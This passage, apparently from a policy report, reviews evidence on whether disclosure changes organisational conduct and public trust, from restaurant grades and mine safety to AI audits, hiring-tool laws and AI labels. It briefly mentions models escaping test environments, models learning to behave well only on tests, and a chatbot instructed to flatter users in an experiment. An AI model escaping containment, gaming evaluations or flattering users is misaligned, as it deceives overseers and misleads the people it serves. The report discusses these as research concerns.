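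New regulations, factory closures and the price of recycling also affected the totals. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in discharges to surface water. One had closed, one had cut production because of weak demand, and one had installed new equipment under an agreement with the government. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior* points out that air and water rules can also change releases of chemicals they don't regulate, because plants may change their processes or materials to comply. Researchers therefore can't isolate the effect of disclosure by excluding the regulated chemicals.

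The register may have had its greatest effect through legislation. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies called the figure paranoid. Their own first reports totalled 2.7 billion pounds. Graham and Miller say these totals helped build support for the stricter Clean Air Act of 1990. If so, disclosure reduced pollution partly by persuading Congress that tighter regulation was also needed.

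### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest. In one experiment, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look, with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer guessed too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice than those who did not have to, and the volunteers did not discount it enough.

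Suppose, using invented figures, that the jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden interest suggests $24, and the volunteer believes it and is wrong by $4. An adviser who has disclosed the interest suggests $28. The volunteer takes off $3 as a precaution and is wrong by $5, despite knowing about the interest.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) investigated two explanations for why disclosure might lead advisers to exaggerate. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel morally licensed to do so because the listener has been warned.

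Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Feedback, penalties and professional norms might also restrain advisers outside a laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain also worked on the original studies, so their view is one side of a continuing dispute.

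The experiments studied individual advisers, and a company might behave differently. Still, an AI developer could use a warning in the same way. After stating in a system card that its model is unreliable on medical questions, the developer might feel freer to sell the model to clinics, and the clinics might not take the warning seriously enough.

### When disclosure worked

| Case | What people saw | Who measured it | Who could act on it | Result |
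|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | A letter in the window | County inspectors | Diners | Higher scores; health effect in doubt |
| Mine safety | Violations by company | Federal inspectors | Investors | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | The factories | Neighbours, journalists, legislators | Large reported fall, partly on paper |
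| Conflicts of interest | A statement of the adviser's interest | The adviser | The person taking the advice | More biased advice |

Of the four cases, the two in which conduct changed most clearly had simple measures, independent inspectors and an audience that could cost the organisation money. The cases differ in too many ways to prove that these features caused the change, but some of the studies test one feature at a time.

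The mining study is the best test of whether the audience matters, because only the place of publication changed while the inspectors and the information stayed the same. *Digitizing Disclosure* used a similar design to study restaurants in San Francisco, which the city already scored for hygiene. When the review site Yelp began to display the scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one alert became less likely to receive a second.

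Pollution reporting is the clearest example of why independent measurement matters, because researchers could find the errors only by comparing companies' figures with data from government monitors and other records. But independent measurement isn't a complete safeguard, since the Los Angeles inspectors appear to have rounded scores up to an A even though they didn't work for the restaurants.

A simple measure works only if readers want roughly the same thing. Diners want to avoid food poisoning, but in a 2005 article from Stanford GSB, Leslie warned that a similar report card might not work for health insurers, because some customers want the lowest price and others the best care. Insurers might also change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria, even if the criteria were poor.

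Disclosure also works better when the organisation can fix the problem. Restaurant hygiene scores in Los Angeles reached their new level by the second quarter of 1998, because an owner can clean a kitchen or repair a refrigerator within days. Factories made their cheap cuts first and then slowed down.

### Face analysis before and after a public audit

The best evidence that publicity changed an AI product comes from an outside audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial programs that classified faces in photographs as male or female. They named three companies, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii, which sells Face++. All three companies' programs made far more errors on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

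Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results the following year in *Actionable Auditing*.

| Program | Overall error, first audit | Overall error, August 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
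| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was close to IBM's and Face++'s original rates, so the improvement was not industry-wide.

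This is weaker evidence than the mining study. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first audit, so we don't know how much they improved over the same period. Five companies is also a small sample, and the named ones might have tuned their programs to photographs like those in the audit. But the improvement was large and fast enough that the audit probably had some effect.

The audit also had most of the features of the successful cases. Outsiders did the measuring, anyone could understand an error rate, and the companies knew how to reduce it, for example by training on more varied photographs. The products it tested are no longer current. IBM said in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said in 2022 that it would retire its gender classification.

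### Hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that select job candidates with certain automated tools to commission an independent bias audit each year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 28% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool.

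For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, which means fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether its tool does. A company that uses software to rank applicants could argue that its recruiters still make their own judgements. Others may use no such tool, or may have posted the audit where applicants would struggle to find it. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

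An employer with an unfavourable audit also has a reason to interpret the law narrowly. Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination, so publishing a ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected candidate sue. The fine for a first failure to publish is at most $500.

The city relied mainly on complaints, though a candidate who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was used. In a December 2025 review of the city's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

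None of this shows whether the law made hiring fairer. To find out, researchers would need the impact ratios of the same tools over several years, ideally alongside those of comparable tools outside the city. With only 18 audits, they could not establish what was typical.

### The UK's register of government algorithms

The UK government asks public bodies to record in a national register what each of their algorithmic tools does, why they use it, what data it relies on and how staff oversee it. The government began piloting this reporting standard as a voluntary scheme in late 2021, and announced in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for central government departments.

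At first the announcement made little difference. The register held only nine records in late November 2024, when the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had added one since the change. The government published a batch of 14 the next month. By January 2025 there were 33, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which still considered this far too few.

The timing suggests public criticism prompted departments to act after the requirement alone had not, although they may already have been preparing the records. The requirement was government policy rather than a statute with penalties, so it is a poor test of what a law with fines would do. The count also measures only how much departments disclosed, and a department could publish an excellent record of a tool that wrongly flags people for benefit fraud without changing the tool.

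### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Evidence about the newest laws has the same limitation. Companies published more after the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, and several rewrote their safety frameworks after SB 53, but neither change shows that their models became safer. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) instead searched Hugging Face for signs that developers were responding to the EU's AI Act.

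The study's data ran to September 2026, about a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The search covered more than 4.2 million documentation cards for models, datasets and applications, a million discussions, and the descriptions of 73 million edits. Two researchers independently classified every match, because most hits for "AIA" had nothing to do with the AI Act. Many came from projects on Arosi, a language whose international code is "aia".

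Only 1,394 cards mentioned the act, or about one in 3,000. About 81% of these contained a brief statement about compliance or responsibility. The owner typically asserted that the model complied, or told users in the EU that compliance was their responsibility, without explaining how anyone had met a requirement. In nine cards, the owner claimed that the act did not apply. The owner of one model mistook a threshold in the Commission's non-binding guidelines for part of the law.

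Users show little sign of policing one another in the discussions. They alleged a violation in 15 of the 41 discussions that mentioned the act, but one person had started ten of those 15. Other users reported that person as spam in three cases, and the owners of two repositories hid the complaints.

In one discussion, an owner said it had withdrawn two old image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the act and partly to tidy up its range of products. The withdrawal was a real change in conduct, but it may not have made anyone safer, since people who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

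Mojica-Hanke and colleagues state that not mentioning the act on Hugging Face does not show non-compliance. A developer could publish a complete training data summary without naming the act, and the search would miss it. Many models on the site are not general-purpose, and many of their owners may have few or no duties under the act. The study also covers only English text at a single point in time. It shows that developers seldom discuss the law where they publish their models, but it can't show whether the law changed what they published, let alone how they built the models.

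A better study would track the same information over time in two groups, as the mining researchers did. For example, it could compare how often developers reported safety tests before and after August 2025, for models available in the EU and for similar models that were not. The second group might be hard to find because most developers release a model everywhere at once.

### How frontier AI compares

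Frontier AI has no equivalent of the hygiene grades that restaurants post in their windows. System cards are long and hard to compare. A single safety grade would be easier to use, but experts disagree about how much weight to give deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers would also aim for the pass mark, as restaurants and inspectors aimed for a hygiene score of 90. Narrower measures might work better, such as how often a model escapes its test environment in a standard set of trials.

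The mining rule is also a useful model for deciding what to report. Fatal accidents are too rare to show much about a company from year to year, so the rule made companies report violations that inspectors found before anyone was hurt. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, most kinds of incident that developers must report to the state involve actual harm.

Independent measurement is weaker in AI than in restaurants or mines. Federal inspectors can enter a mine without its owner's consent, and they visit every underground mine at least four times a year. Frontier developers mostly test themselves, so their reports are closer to those in the pollution register, where reported figures can improve without a real change in behaviour. For example, a developer could report fewer incidents by changing its definition of an incident, even if its models behaved no better.

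Diners could respond to a bad disclosure by choosing another restaurant, and investors could sell their shares. Customers of frontier AI have less reason to act on a bad safety report, because the worst harm would fall mostly on other people and switching may mean giving up a more capable model. Business customers have more influence over failures that affect them directly, such as wrong answers or leaked data.

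Investors are a more promising audience than the public. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft already file financial reports in the United States, so Congress could require them to include AI incidents, much as it required mining companies to include safety violations. The effect might be small, because mine safety citations can lead to fines or the closure of a mine, while SB 53's fines would hardly matter to shareholders in companies of this size. Shareholders would probably care more about lawsuits, lost customers or a regulator with the power to stop a release.

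Finally, a frontier developer may not know how to fix the problems it discloses. It can restrict access to a model or tighten security around the weights fairly quickly. Making a model reliably honest is much harder, because methods for controlling what a model learns are imperfect. If a developer publishes an embarrassing result and retrains the model until its score improves, the model may have learned to behave well only on the test.

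## Whether disclosure makes people trust AI, and whether it should

A disclosure can change what people think of an AI system even if its developer changes nothing. Extra trust in a bad system does harm, so disclosure should be judged by whether it helps people trust reliable systems and doubt unreliable ones. Many experiments can't show this because they measure only how much trust people have.

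### O'Neill's argument

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, which collects excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) disputes the idea that openness cures mistrust. She begins by arguing that we need trust only when we lack guarantees. Someone with proof that a product was safe would not need to trust its maker. Since trust always carries a risk, we should place it carefully.

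Disclosure should therefore not aim simply to increase trust. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill gives the example of people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and would have done better to trust less. A disclosure that leads a hospital to reject a bad triage model has therefore succeeded, even though it lowered trust in that model. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* similarly argues that audits should reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness.

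O'Neill's next premise is that people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to its source and check it. A lot of information does not help if nobody can do this. A hospital can compare a published error rate with its own records, but it can't repeat most of the tests in a 200-page system card.

O'Neill then argues that deception is the real threat to trust, and that transparency removes secrecy but not necessarily deception. It can even encourage people to be less honest. A head teacher who knows that a pupil will read a reference may write something bland, much as developers wrote that their training data "may include" personal information. In her essay *A Point of View*, she adds that untrustworthy people withhold evidence, fiddle it or "smother it in glossy publicity".

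O'Neill concludes that organisations should explain their successes and failures to independent judges who have the time and experience to assess the evidence. She calls this "intelligent accountability". It resembles the embedded assessments that some AI developers have begun to allow. She is wary of standard performance indicators because people work towards the indicator. Schools, for instance, have a reason to choose whichever exam board sets the easiest papers.

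This part of her argument conflicts with the case for standard formats, which make products easier to compare. Restaurant grades support both sides, since diners used them but inspectors seem to have graded generously.

The historical evidence is the weakest part of O'Neill's argument. She observes that reported trust fell while transparency spread, but many other things changed over the same years. She also doubts the polls herself, because people who say they distrust water companies still drink tap water. She accepts that some secrecy helps deceivers, and a developer that hides its worst test results is an obvious case. Her argument is therefore a good reason to make disclosures easier to check, but not to publish less about safety.

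### Seeing inside a system

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question a different assumption, that people who can see inside a system can understand and control it. They describe ten limits of transparency, some of them technical. When image software mislabelled photographs of Black people, its engineers could not say exactly where the fault lay, despite full access to its design. A system that keeps learning may also have changed by the time anyone finishes inspecting it.

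Exposure works through shame or pressure, so it has little effect on an organisation powerful enough to ignore both. Ananny and Crawford cite data brokers, whose trade has so far survived calls for openness. An organisation can also comply but hide what matters, for example by printing its records on hundreds of reams of paper so that nobody finds the important page.

One proposal is to study how software, staff and institutions work together. In a hospital, nurses might ignore a triage model's warnings on busy nights, and nobody would learn this from the model's code or its published error rate.

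The technical objections are strongest against publishing code or model weights. An error rate describes what a system does, so it can be useful to people who don't know how the system works. The objection about power applies to any disclosure, including a safety framework from a company that can easily afford the fine for breaking it.

### Who reads disclosures

Perhaps few people read disclosures. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, covering businesses from mortgage lenders to dog breeders. It surveyed research on whether mandated disclosure works and concluded that it generally fails.

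Their explanation is that too many people have to get too much right. Lawmakers must identify the facts that matter and define them clearly. Companies must then assemble and present those facts properly, often against their own interests. Finally, a person who may never have faced the decision must find the information, understand it and work out what it implies. That person also receives disclosures from banks, doctors, websites and insurers, and can't study them all.

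Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that a disclosure law can do harm by taking the place of better regulation. Summarizing their case later in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

That goes too far, since diners in Los Angeles did respond to hygiene grades. But a diner can read a letter grade in a window in a second, and most disclosures take much longer to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are also criticizing a particular kind of disclosure, in which a law makes one party give another standard information to help with a choice. California's training data summaries fit that description because their sponsor wanted consumers to use them. System cards fit it less well because most of their likely readers are specialists.

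Defenders of disclosure reply that specialists such as journalists, researchers and rival companies can study a long document and tell the public if something is wrong. The Midas Project did this in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

For this to work regularly, specialists need enough detail to check what a company says, and enough time and money to do it. They don't always have all three, and even the specialists who noticed that GPT-5.4 Pro's card was missing found out by accident. Rivals have the money, but they may exaggerate a competitor's faults or keep quiet about faults they share. Someone with power over the company must also act on what the readers find. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without such a critical audience.

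The public then still has to decide which specialists to believe. O'Neill anticipates this problem, writing that openness may add to uncertainty unless people already trust those who sort and assess the information. She also complains that newspapers don't have to make their evidence accessible. Specialists who publish their methods and data are easier to trust because other specialists can catch their mistakes.

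### Measuring well-placed trust

Suppose a hospital tries two triage programs, one that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time. A nurse working alone is right 80% of the time. If the nurse follows a program with accuracy *a* in a share *r* of cases, chosen at random, and decides alone in the rest, then:

share of correct decisions = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × 80%

At first the nurse knows nothing about either program and follows each half the time. The table shows what happens over 2,000 patients, 1,000 with each program, if the hospital then gives the nurse one of two documents.

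| | Reliance on the 95% program | Reliance on the 70% program | Average reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1,625 |
| Reassuring brochure | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1,635 |
| Clear error rates | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1,725 |

The brochure raises reliance on both programs equally, so the nurse makes 30 more correct decisions with the better program and 20 fewer with the worse one. Disclosing the error rates doesn't change average reliance, but the nurse makes 100 more correct decisions. In a survey of average trust, the brochure would therefore look like a success and the error rates like a failure.

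Researchers can also examine each decision separately, counting it as over-reliance when a user accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when a user rejects right advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that as users' trust rose, over-reliance rose (correlations from 0.50 to 0.78) and under-reliance fell (−0.90 to −0.74). These correlations come from interactions grouped by level of trust, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is for a single decision. Still, the pattern suggests that a general rise in trust would replace some errors with others.

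Trust that matches performance does not always produce the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which people made better decisions when a model appeared more confident than it was. This could happen if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. But the same exaggeration would mislead users of a bad model, and it is the kind of deception O'Neill warns about.

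### Telling people that someone used AI

The best-known experiments on AI disclosure concern people who admit to using AI in their work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 of them, with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

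Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the use of AI. This gives people a reason to disclose it if they expect to be found out, and to stay silent if they don't. A rule requiring disclosure would penalise those who obey it unless enforcement is good enough to catch the rest.

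In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann tested three reasons for the penalty. Participants thought people who disclosed AI use worked in a less typical way, were less committed to the job and were less authentic. These judgements concern the person's conduct and effort, so trust could fall even if the work was just as good. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, the researchers say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

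### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels on text and images have similar effects on what people say they believe. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. It did so whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it. The experimenters thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. In another study, readers trusted labelled articles less even though they rated them accurate and fair.

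*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirmed in a nationally representative sample of British adults that people perceive content as less accurate when it has an AI label. The effect did not differ significantly between one-sided and balanced content.

People who give a message a lower rating may still be persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages were almost equally persuasive whether they were labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or not labelled. A label showing a message's source gives readers no reason to think its arguments are bad.

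A label's wording also affects how people respond. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes labels that describe how a post was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only disclosed AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people correctly linked the words "AI Generated" with AI content but took "Deepfake" to mean that someone intended to deceive them.

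Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. Researchers studying warnings on disputed posts found an "implied truth effect", in which posts without a warning gained credibility because others had one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, in which saying that AI had written a profile reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

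If AI labels work like warnings on disputed posts, the EU's labelling duty could help the propagandists it is meant to restrain. If they ignored the law and published a fake photograph without a label, some viewers would take the missing label as a sign that the photograph was real. An honest publisher who labelled a harmless illustration would also lose some credibility.

### Why these results do not apply to transparency reports

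Schilke and Reimann studied people and firms that had used AI for work that others expected a human to do, so their experiments don't show that AI companies lose trust by publishing safety reports. Readers of an OpenAI system card already know that the company makes AI, so they have little reason to feel that it has avoided effort or passed off a machine's work as its own.

An "AI-generated" label also gives different information from a published error rate. The label only describes how something was produced, and it means much the same on a good article as on a bad one. An error rate can be good or bad news, so requiring every company to publish one could raise trust in some models and lower it in others. Most of the label experiments also tested members of the public reacting to something they had just seen, while a hospital's purchasing committee can take weeks and ask the seller questions.

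The results might carry over if a developer disclosed that AI had written its safety report or judged its test results, because readers might doubt that the staff had thought about the risks themselves. The finding about exposure might also apply to a company that conceals a bad result, but these experiments did not test that.

### Telling people about a system's limits

Experiments on warnings, briefings and certificates are more relevant to company disclosures. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain AI notice with a warning about how the AI behaves. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal conflict with the same chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Only the banner above the conversation varied.

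| Banner | Trust in the chatbot | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is AI, not human | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | Lower | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| The same, plus a warning about harm to relationships and well-being | Lower | No detectable change | No detectable change |

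The warnings lowered trust slightly, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations depending on the banner and the kind of trust. They had no clear effect on how right people thought they were, though the results don't rule out a small one. The chatbot's flattery still seems to have influenced participants who saw a warning about as much as those who didn't. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot made people feel understood whether or not they saw a warning, or that people thought the warning applied to others.

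This experiment used only one chatbot, so it could not show whether trust tracked reliability. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions and asked how much they trusted each assessment. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI was right more often in some sets than in others. The researchers measured the distance between participants' trust and the AI's performance.

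Before the task, participants received one of five briefings. Some saw no examples, and others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that blurring or rotating a picture could change the AI's answer. Only this last briefing reliably changed how well trust matched performance, and the change appeared only in ratings of individual cases and on some measures of performance. Trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not learn which predictions were correct.

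Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the briefing. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the briefing added about 3%. But some of the difference between these effects is built into the measure. If everyone had rated their trust at 70 out of 100 for every set, the gap between trust and performance would still have varied between sets. The set explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the briefing explained a further 5%.

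Certificates have had mixed results. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated financial adviser. One group was told that a reliable agency had certified the adviser's processes as unbiased, and another that a mathematical proof showed it would take their investment preferences into account. Neither statement made much difference to trust compared with no information. The median investment was €65,000 with the mathematically proven adviser, compared with €50,000, but Tausch and colleagues treat this as only a descriptive difference.

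Participants' trust then changed substantially when they learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed. A single result is poor evidence of how good an adviser is, since even a good one can lose money in a bad year. The proof was much stronger evidence, but it showed only that the adviser would respect a customer's preferences, so people had some reason not to treat it as a promise of profit.

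In earlier studies that Tausch and colleagues also review, seals on shopping websites increased trust in one study and had no effect in another, and AI certification labels had no effect in an experiment. One explanation is that a seal helps only when people start with little trust in a product. In a survey, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important. People may therefore say they value a certificate but hardly respond to one.

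The same caution applies to *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, which reports patients' views on prototype labels for medical AI. Accuracy figures and regulatory approval often increased patients' trust. Patients also wanted to know about false alarms and missed cases, and expected a clinician to explain the label.

Professionals do not always judge AI well either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, 11 of which reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Useful explanations, signals of certainty and feedback on performance all seemed to help. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and their decisions became much worse when the AI was wrong.

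An overall error rate is more useful to a hospital's purchasing committee than to its nurses. A nurse has to decide whether to believe the model about one patient, and an overall error rate of 5% doesn't show which patients the model is wrong about. Error rates for particular symptoms or age groups would help more, as would regular feedback on which of the model's earlier recommendations were right.
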